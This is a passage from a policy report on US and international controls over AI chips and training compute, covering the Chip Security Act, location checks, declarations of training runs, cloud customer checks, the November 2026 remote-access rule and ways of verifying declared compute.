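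The duty to report diversion stayed in the bill longer. In early March 2026, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, still described reporting as mandatory. By June, the bill let Commerce decide whether to require reports, and in more situations than before. The original bill required a company to report only if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The amendment let Commerce require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after allowing time for repairs. A company could then have to report a chip that did not respond, even if nobody knew where it was.

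The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) shows that this version already allowed audits, company certifications or location trackers. It also required companies that did not need an export licence to answer Commerce's requests for information.

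In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defence bill on July 22 by four votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

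House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach all three measures to the final package. Eastland's sources said on December 4 that the measures had changed little. The Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. CSET rejected inventory software as too weak to use alone, so the Act's effectiveness depends largely on how the final text and Commerce's rule define monitoring.

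Leaders expected to release the package within days, but Congress had not passed it by December 5. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes a continuing fight over its provisions on military cooperation with Israel. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

### From backdoors to "infeasible"

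On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The following week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that chips should not have backdoors or kill switches because hackers could exploit them.

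That argument applies more to a kill switch than to a location check. A timing check needs a signed reply from the chip, but it doesn't let the server turn the chip off. The original bill made the two easier to confuse by asking Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, according to Infobae. The objection was stronger against the original bill than against the version before the committee that month, which let companies use inspections instead. By then, engineers had also built the prototype that located an H100, although nobody had tested the method at scale.

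Other companies supported the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which a group of companies rejected the claim that the bill would hurt American sales abroad. Companies that sell location technology have also lobbied for it. Like the tax-stamp printers in the dispute over cigarettes, they may be right about the technology, but a mandate would bring them customers.

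In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from that year's defence package. The bill would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said at a December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were again asking the White House in September to remove or soften the chip provisions.

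Nvidia also told MIT Technology Review in early October that the diversion found so far was tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had. Nvidia was counting only the diversion that authorities and journalists had found, but even the alleged cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, which would be roughly 15% of China's AI computing power if every allegation were true. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips in total make up about a third.

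#### Foster's account and the Megaspeed affair

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's position. He said the company's representatives had told him in private technical talks that of course they could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but Nvidia's November 30 decision to make foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence fits his account.

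Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought Nvidia chips, is under investigation for smuggling. The company says it follows export control law.

The affair made it harder for Nvidia to argue that Congress should rely on the company's own checks of its customers. It also raised questions about the Commerce Department. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had allowed Teter to speak to enforcement officials about their Megaspeed investigation. The officials told Teter that sharing information about an open case would be highly unusual.

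Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) also reports new momentum, but attributes part of it to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker of the House in January, said he would work to keep the provisions in the defence bill. The scandal cannot explain all of the bill's progress, because the bill had cleared the House committee in March and was part of the Senate's package months before the scandal. The scandal probably did more to stop Nvidia from getting the provisions removed at the last stage, as the company had the year before.

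### The case for the bill

Supporters point first to the prosecutions. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites the Supermicro case and another from March 2026, in which prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. That is about $283,000 each, so the 600 items were probably servers. FDD Action adds that American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, which makes each smuggled chip valuable to Chinese developers.

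Location checks could reduce smuggling even if the police never caught the smugglers. Suppose a front company in Southeast Asia orders $50 million worth of servers every month and sends them all to China. If nobody visits the company for a year, it gets $600 million worth of servers. If the chips in each order have to pass a location check within 60 days, and the supplier stops selling when the first ones fail, the company gets two or three orders, worth $100 million to $150 million. The smuggler then has to set up another company and persuade a supplier to trust it.

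A smuggler could respond by placing one very large order and sending the chips to China before the first check was due, so suppliers would still have to vet large new customers before shipping.

Supporters also argue that checks would allow more exports. At present, an official might refuse to license 10,000 chips for an honest Malaysian company just because another Malaysian company diverted its chips. If the honest company could regularly show where its chips were, the official would have less reason to refuse. The original bill's stated aims included larger and faster shipments to partner countries. But under the June amendment, Commerce only has to tell Congress whether it recommends looser controls for chips with security mechanisms, so exporters would have to meet the new requirements without any guarantee of easier licences.

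Huizenga has also presented the bill as a way to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback. But as of mid-November the administration had not endorsed it.

The bill would not limit legal chip sales to China. The committee revealed in November that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some approved chips may be weaker than an H100 and some may not have been delivered. But legal sales on that scale could matter as much as smuggling, and Congress would have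 to limit them through the AI Overwatch Act.

### The case against the bill

The security objection is that a location check gives hackers something new to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that a flaw could compromise the systems the chips power, including those of American allies. If every exported server ran the same location program, one serious bug would affect all of them. A hacker who took over the program's update system might be able to install malicious code in thousands of data centres.

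The size of this risk depends on the program's design. A program that can only read a chip's identity and answer a challenge is less dangerous than one that can change settings or install updates by itself. The June amendment directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it considers stronger mechanisms. A customer could avoid the program if Commerce accepted inspections instead, but the government's record, which might list the location of every exported chip, could still leak.

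Opponents also object to the cost, which nobody has estimated well. The Congressional Budget Office expected answering Commerce's requests for information to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which it classifies a private-sector mandate as large. That estimate covers only companies that do not need a licence. The office did not count what licensed exporters would spend on the mechanisms, because no company is entitled to a licence.

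A rough calculation suggests that inspections would be affordable. Inspecting 300 foreign data centres twice a year at $20,000 a visit would cost $12 million a year. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October, according to Eastland. Small exporters could find inspections harder to afford, and shipping delays could cost more than the inspections.

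The objection about foreign trust is harder to answer. The Chinese regulator's summons shows that a tracking proposal can cause suspicion before it becomes law. The June amendment has no exception for chips that the United States lets companies sell to China, so Chinese buyers could face location checks too. Customers in other countries may also worry that the US government will know how many chips they own and where the chips are. If they bought fewer American chips as a result, competitors such as Huawei would have more money to improve their own chips.

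But defeating the bill would not remove the suspicion. China questioned Nvidia about the H20 when no American law required a tracking function, and it could do so again. The effect on sales will probably depend on what other chips buyers can get. A Malaysian cloud company may accept a location check to get better chips, or to get them sooner. It would have more reason to refuse if a Chinese supplier offered nearly equal chips without the check.

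### Acting on alerts

A failed check is useful only if someone follows it up. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need ten more full-time employees under the committee's version, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Congress would have to provide the money separately. Besides following up failed checks, these employees would have to write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

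Suppose American companies have a million covered chips abroad, and each month 1,000 legitimate ones send no signal for long enough to cause an alert. If these chips are in groups of 20, BIS has 50 cases a month, or 600 a year. At 40 hours a case, that is 24,000 hours a year. Ten employees working 1,800 hours a year have only 18,000 hours, even if they do nothing else. BIS could make exporters investigate first and pass on only the cases they cannot explain, but an exporter may be reluctant to accuse a good customer.

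The Act would cost an estimated $2 million a year, less than half a percent of the administration's budget request for BIS, so the general budget would have to fund most of the capacity to act on alerts.

BIS would also write the rules, with advice from the companies that have to follow them. The testimony about Megaspeed includes an example of how close this relationship can be. In early 2026, Commerce showed Nvidia the conditions it planned to put on sales of the H200 chip to China. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for edits, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' views on a call with government agencies. Commerce said it had long been normal to discuss proposed conditions with licence applicants. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits.

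#### Paying whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill that the Senate has passed, would reward people who report export violations to BIS. Whistleblowers can reveal things that location checks don't. A worker at a logistics company may see someone repack servers for China weeks before the chips miss their first check. An accountant may notice that a data centre has bought thousands of chips but pays almost nothing for electricity.

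Whistleblower rewards could be large. BIS could impose a fine of up to $100 million for a $50 million diversion. A whistleblower who received 10% of that would get $10 million, probably more than the smuggler paid them to keep quiet. But a reward that comes out of a fine depends on collecting the fine. If the offender is a shell company with no assets, the whistleblower may take a serious risk and get nothing.

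### Licences that a chip must verify

The Chip Security Act would not give BIS a way to turn off a chip, even if BIS confirmed that the chip was in China. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and would require each chip to verify its licence before going online.

Each chip could carry a digital licence, signed with the issuer's secret key, that expires after 30 days. The chip would check the signature and date before starting work. To renew the licence, the owner would have to show that the chip was still in a permitted place. A smuggled chip might keep working until its licence expired, but would then stop, even in a data centre with no outside connection. This would close a gap in ordinary location checks, which a smuggler can escape by keeping chips offline.

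A shorter licence gives a smuggler less use of a diverted chip, but leaves honest companies more exposed to failures of the licensing server. If licences lasted one day, a two-day failure could shut down an honest company's whole data centre. A one-year licence would give a smuggler time to train several models before the chips stopped. A 30-day licence renewed every week would let honest owners keep running through a failure of about three weeks.

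The check would have to run in the chip's protected hardware or firmware, because an owner could remove ordinary software. Chips already sold might not support it. Anyone who stole the issuer's secret key could issue valid licences for smuggled chips, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down honest companies' chips.

Foster's plan would also give the United States the power that Nvidia and China's regulator warned about in 2025. If the US government controlled licence renewals, a country that relied on American chips for its hospitals or banks would have to trust every future administration to keep renewing them. Foreign buyers would have a much better reason to object to that than to a location check.

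## Declaring training runs and cloud customers

A chip that passes every location check may still be used by a company that could not legally buy it, or to train a model that no government knows about. Governments have mostly turned to declarations to learn about the users and their models. Developers report on the models they train, and compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, check and sometimes report who their customers are.

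### Estimating training compute

Most of the laws on developers apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute that legislators treat as a rough sign of how powerful a model will be. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts, whereas it can only test the model's abilities later. The usual estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters) and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more.

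A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the 10^26 threshold in most American laws and bills. The developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

For models that use only some of their weights for each token, *N* counts only those weights. If the example model used 40 billion weights for each token, the same training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

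A second estimate starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × time × share of that speed achieved.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives an Nvidia H100 a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,832. US export law calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. With 16-bit numbers, an H100's speed is therefore about 990 trillion operations a second. Real training runs might achieve 40% of this, partly because chips have to wait for data from each other. At that rate, 30,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and take about 97 days to perform 10^26 operations. Training with 8-bit numbers can be up to twice as fast.

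A regulator can compare the two estimates. If a developer declares the 3.6 × 10^25 model but rented 30,000 H100s for 97 days, the declaration leaves out about two thirds of the computation. The developer may have used the rest for failed runs and small experiments, but the regulator would need technical evidence to confirm that.

### When to register

Suppose a developer starts a training run of 10^26 operations in January, finishes in April, uses the model inside the company for six months and puts it on sale in October. A register of training runs would list the run before January, a register of models would list the model in April, and a register of services would list the service only in October.

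Registering runs gives a government the most warning, but the entry is only a forecast. The developer may abandon the run or, if results are good, continue past a threshold it had expected to stay under. An entry for a finished model can include the compute actually used and the results of safety tests, but by then the model exists and someone could steal it. Services are the easiest to check, because anyone can see that an unregistered chatbot is operating. But a register of services would miss the six months of internal use and any model the company never released.

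### The American order of 2023

The first American attempt to require declarations was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the 10^26 threshold as an example of a reporting duty that chips might one day support.

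Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about training that was planned or under way, how they protected it, who held the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s running at full speed with 16-bit numbers.

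In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. Each company would have notified BIS of any such runs or clusters that it had or planned to have within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The developer in the example would have declared its January run in October. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, so the industry's total paperwork would have been light.

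President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. Since then, the United States has had no general federal requirement to declare training runs.

### Notification in the European Union

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers must do so within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers reserve chips and prepare data long before a large run, so in its guidelines the Commission expects them to estimate the number of operations before they start. The duty can therefore produce a record of a training run, even though the Act is about models. The duty applies only to companies that put models on the EU market.

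A provider can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the amount of compute used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Providers of designated models must test them, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but it sets no date for the first list. A public list would be useful because a competitor or former employee could notice that a model was missing, which they can't do when notifications are confidential.

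### State laws in America

Several states acted after the federal order lapsed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan. Every three months, these larger developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The office could therefore learn about the example model before October, though probably only in general terms. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

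New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, has similar definitions but adds a register of developers. Large developers must file a statement of their identity and owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The filing covers the company rather than each training run, so the office will know that the company trains large models but won't necessarily know which runs are in progress.

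### China's filing system

Under rules from 2023, China requires companies to register generative AI services that are offered to the public and can influence public opinion. The company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. There is no compute threshold, so a small chatbot may need to be registered while a much larger model used only in a laboratory does not.

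The company submits information about its training data and test results. A 2024 technical standard calls for testing the model on at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Officials call the process a filing, but it works much like a licence because companies generally don't launch until it goes through. The regulator publishes the names of the services, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. The system mainly covers content that reaches the public, so it provides little information about how much compute Chinese developers have.

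### Proposals for a model register

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the Carnegie Endowment's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of large AI models in a 2023 essay. Developers would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, data and capabilities to the government. They saw this as a step before regulation, since officials could not write sensible rules for models they knew nothing about.

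Convergence Analysis developed the idea in a 2024 report that Hadfield co-wrote. The proposed register would record each model's design, the compute and data that went into it, and the results of its safety evaluations. Developers that failed to register could be fined, but the main penalty would be losing customers, because other companies would be allowed to use only registered models.

This would be a strong threat to a company that wants to sell its model to banks and hospitals, because those customers could look it up in the register before signing a contract. It would mean little to a developer that uses its model only internally, or to someone who posts the weights online anonymously.

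### The federal bills

Congress returned to the subject in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that might have overridden the three state laws. In July the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, followed it with the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the largest models.

This bill would create a federal register of AI developers. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A company would have to register if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Starting a year after the bill became law, such a company could not develop or operate a covered model without filing a statement of its identity, offices, main owners and contacts, renewing it every year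 and paying a fee. A new Commerce Department official would publish the list of companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that smaller developers of covered models would still have to publish a report at release.

The spending test would allow some runs to go unregistered. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, the 97-day run costs about $140 million, so a new company could carry out several before it had spent $1 billion. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions. The penalty for breaking the bill's other reporting duties would be up to $1 million a day.

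The table compares these duties.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | What the company declares | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and proposed rule (ended 2025) | 10^26 operations | Runs and large clusters | Every quarter | BIS |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The model | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The model's uses and limits; for large developers, risks of internal use | At release; normally every three months | The public; Office of Emergency Services |
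| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | The developer and its owners | Before it develops or operates such models | Department of Financial Services |
| China's 2023 rules | A public service that can influence opinion | The service, its data and test results | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 10^26 operations; $1 billion spending for registration | The developer and its owners; the model | Every year; at release | Commerce Department; the public |

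The July bill would have stopped states from adding similar duties. Trahan has since rewritten it without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version was expected to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as one of three serious federal bills under consideration on December 4.

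The other two bills would go further than a register. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use would cover the six months that a register of services misses. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

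Two other proposals set different thresholds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose pausing the development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, if the operator had also earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

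### Asking the compute provider

A developer that wants to hide a training run won't declare it, but if the developer rents its chips, the compute provider knows how many it used, for how long and who paid. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed "know your customer" checks for large compute purchases, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. Providers would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government.

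These records set an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most about 5 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, and more likely about 2 × 10^25. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 operations, but not one above the EU threshold. The customer could also train for 60 days with one provider, save the weights and continue with another. Each provider would then have records of only half of the run, and somebody would have to add them up to find its full size.

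#### The unfinished rule on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned them, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would also have had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. American customers were exempt from these checks, so a foreign company could have avoided them by renting through an American front company.

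Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the report on training but not for the identity checks, which came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The department has not finished that part of the rule either.

#### Warnings and conditions

BIS used its export powers to make sellers ask about cloud customers. In May 2025, it warned chip sellers about supplying data centres that trained models for companies headquartered in China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Sellers were supposed to treat this as a red flag for possible use in weapons or military intelligence and investigate before proceeding, but the policy did not require a licence for every such sale.

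In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences to export certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists customer checks and limits on remote access among the conditions. Applicants also had to name any intended cloud users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. But this requirement covered only the chips that needed those licences. Thousands of other chips in Southeast Asian data centres could serve Chinese customers without anyone having to name those customers under this rule.

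### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS addressed those data centres in an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but renting them abroad had seemed legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the user no hardware or software.

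A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s are enough to exceed the threshold.

This threshold is a speed, whereas the thresholds in the laws on training are total numbers of operations. At 40% of their full speed, 758 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore covers many customers too small to train a model subject to the American laws on developers.

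A data centre has to add up the chips that all its covered customers use. If it rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, the combined 12.7 million TPP is over the limit. It also has to count the chips in "linked" data centres that share resources and work. Two separate sites with 700 H100s each would stay below the limit, unless the customer could use them together.

#### Knowing the customer's customer

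The chip supplier has to ask the data centre how it checks its own customers and keep the answers for BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in the covered countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. This removes the supplier's usual incentive to avoid asking questions.

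National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty continues after the sale, so a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts using its existing chips for covered customers. The rule also covers access through intermediaries. For example, a data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore software company with no Chinese owner may need a licence if it knows the company is using them to train a model for a Chinese client.

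Data centres that already provide significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide each application individually. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to have had the 12 million TPP threshold in mind.

There is an exception for data centres that serve covered companies only with recommendation systems, such as software that ranks videos or products in an app, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception ends if the customer uses the system to generate new content. An operator who can see only that the chips are busy may find it hard to tell a ranking system from a chatbot, so it will probably rely on the customer's word.

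#### An older limit with a new reading

BIS also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a covered company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The new threshold does not replace this test. A data centre that rented all of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company would be below 12 million TPP but could still come under the older rule.

This reading could mean that past business was illegal. BIS has asked companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban existed all along without many companies noticing it. A company that relied on BIS's earlier advice when it rented out chips now has to decide whether to report itself for something it may have reasonably believed was legal.

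The rule also requires monthly reports to BIS when American-owned companies receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence. These reports could form part of a register of exported chips. The customer checks will not produce a register of cloud users, because suppliers and data centres keep most of the records. BIS will have to ask for them, as American police have to ask gun dealers for theirs.

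#### The legal basis and the remaining gap

A court might decide that BIS lacks the power to regulate this kind of service. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use through the cloud. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 to 22, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

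Congress could settle part of the question through the AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip measures intended for the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that the act's updated version would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

The November rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses access to 1,000 chips in Malaysia could try to rent 1,000 in Texas. American officials could investigate a Texas data centre more easily than a Malaysian one, but because the rule on cloud customers is unfinished, the data centre's owner has no general duty to find out who is behind the account.

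### Thresholds age

A fixed threshold covers more companies as training runs grow, so a duty meant for a few leading companies can spread to many others, some well behind the leaders. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that compute in the largest runs has increased more than fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run took 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about 20 months. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold.

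At the same time, developers are learning to get the same abilities from less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. A regulator that raised the threshold to spare smaller companies would therefore also exempt models as capable as those the original threshold was meant to cover.

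The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, even in response to the efficiency gains they would have to consider when setting it. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold in either direction and designate individual models below it, which makes the EU law easier to keep up to date.

As computing got cheaper, Lieu's $100 million threshold would exempt larger training runs without any decision by officials. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. At $1 an hour, it would buy twice as many.

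These problems weaken compute as a measure of danger, but a regulator still needs some way to choose which companies must report. Compute is easier to estimate in advance than ability, and a company that reports a harmless model mostly just loses some time. The problems are a much stronger objection if passing the threshold leads to a ban or a long pause, as it would under the Sanders and Casar bills.

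### Computation outside the main run

Developers often continue training after the model has finished learning from its main body of text. They may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the computer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count the computation used in this later training. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^25 in later training would be over 10^26 only because both are counted.

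It is less clear what should happen when a second company does the later training. A company that downloads a model and uses a little compute to adapt it has not done the original developer's work, but it may have removed the model's safeguards. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the second company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original run used 9 × 10^25 operations, the second company could generally use up to 3 × 10^25, which would take thousands of H100s several months, without taking on a provider's duties.

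Distillation, training one model on the output of another, can hide even more. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. If a much larger model generated many of those tokens, the smaller one may acquire some of the larger model's abilities with far less compute. Under the EU's guidelines, developers should count the compute they use to generate their own training data, but a developer that buys answers from someone else's service does not know how much compute went into them.

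None of these thresholds includes the computation a finished model does for its users. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight, a third as many as in training. Once the model with 400 billion weights has processed 45 trillion tokens for users, it has used as much compute as its training did. More importantly, a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. A customer could have it try a problem 1,000 times and keep the best answer, without changing the amount of compute on the training declaration.

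A register could address this by collecting test results at different amounts of computation, along with the total used in training. Cloud records would also help, because they show how many chips a customer uses, whether it is training a model or running one. The November rule counts both kinds of work, with an exception for recommendation systems.

### Customers behind subsidiaries

A cloud company can know its customer's name without knowing whom the customer works for. US chip controls have covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since 2023, but incomplete enforcement may have let some of them obtain chips. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies got advanced processors through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia after the Trump administration stopped enforcing a wider set of licence rules in May 2025. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance reminding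 exporters that a licence depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, even if the buyer itself is in Malaysia.

Ownership checks can catch a subsidiary that appears in company records, but they work less well if a Chinese company pays a Malaysian businessman to hold all the shares in his own name. The data centre would see a local owner with valid papers. It might be suspicious that a firm with two employees rents 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $17.5 million a year at $2 an hour each. But the data centre earns that money, so it has a reason to accept a weak explanation.

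BIS can put a suspicious company on its Entity List, which requires others to get a licence before supplying that company with controlled goods. Lau and colleagues report that BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on November 23, 2026. A data centre can check the list in seconds, but a newly created front company will not be on it. The November rule gives BIS another way to reach such a customer, because a data centre that cannot explain who controls the customer may have trouble buying more chips.

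## Checking what developers declare about training runs

A developer that declares a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold in most American laws, might actually have used twice as many. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

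*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into confirming that a declared run took place as described and confirming that the developer carried out no other large runs. The second task is harder because a run that never happened leaves no evidence for the developer to hand over. The usual solution is for inspectors to establish what all the chips were doing, so that none could have been used for a hidden run.

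### Shavit's scheme

Shavit worked out the most detailed early version of this idea in 2023. It starts with the chips recording the weights during training. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights, called a shard, and updates it after every training step. The chip's firmware would pause the work at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copy the shard to the owner's storage. It would also calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the copied data, and either keep it on the chip or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the owner could not later hand over a different shard undetected. No one could learn anything useful about the model from the hash alone.

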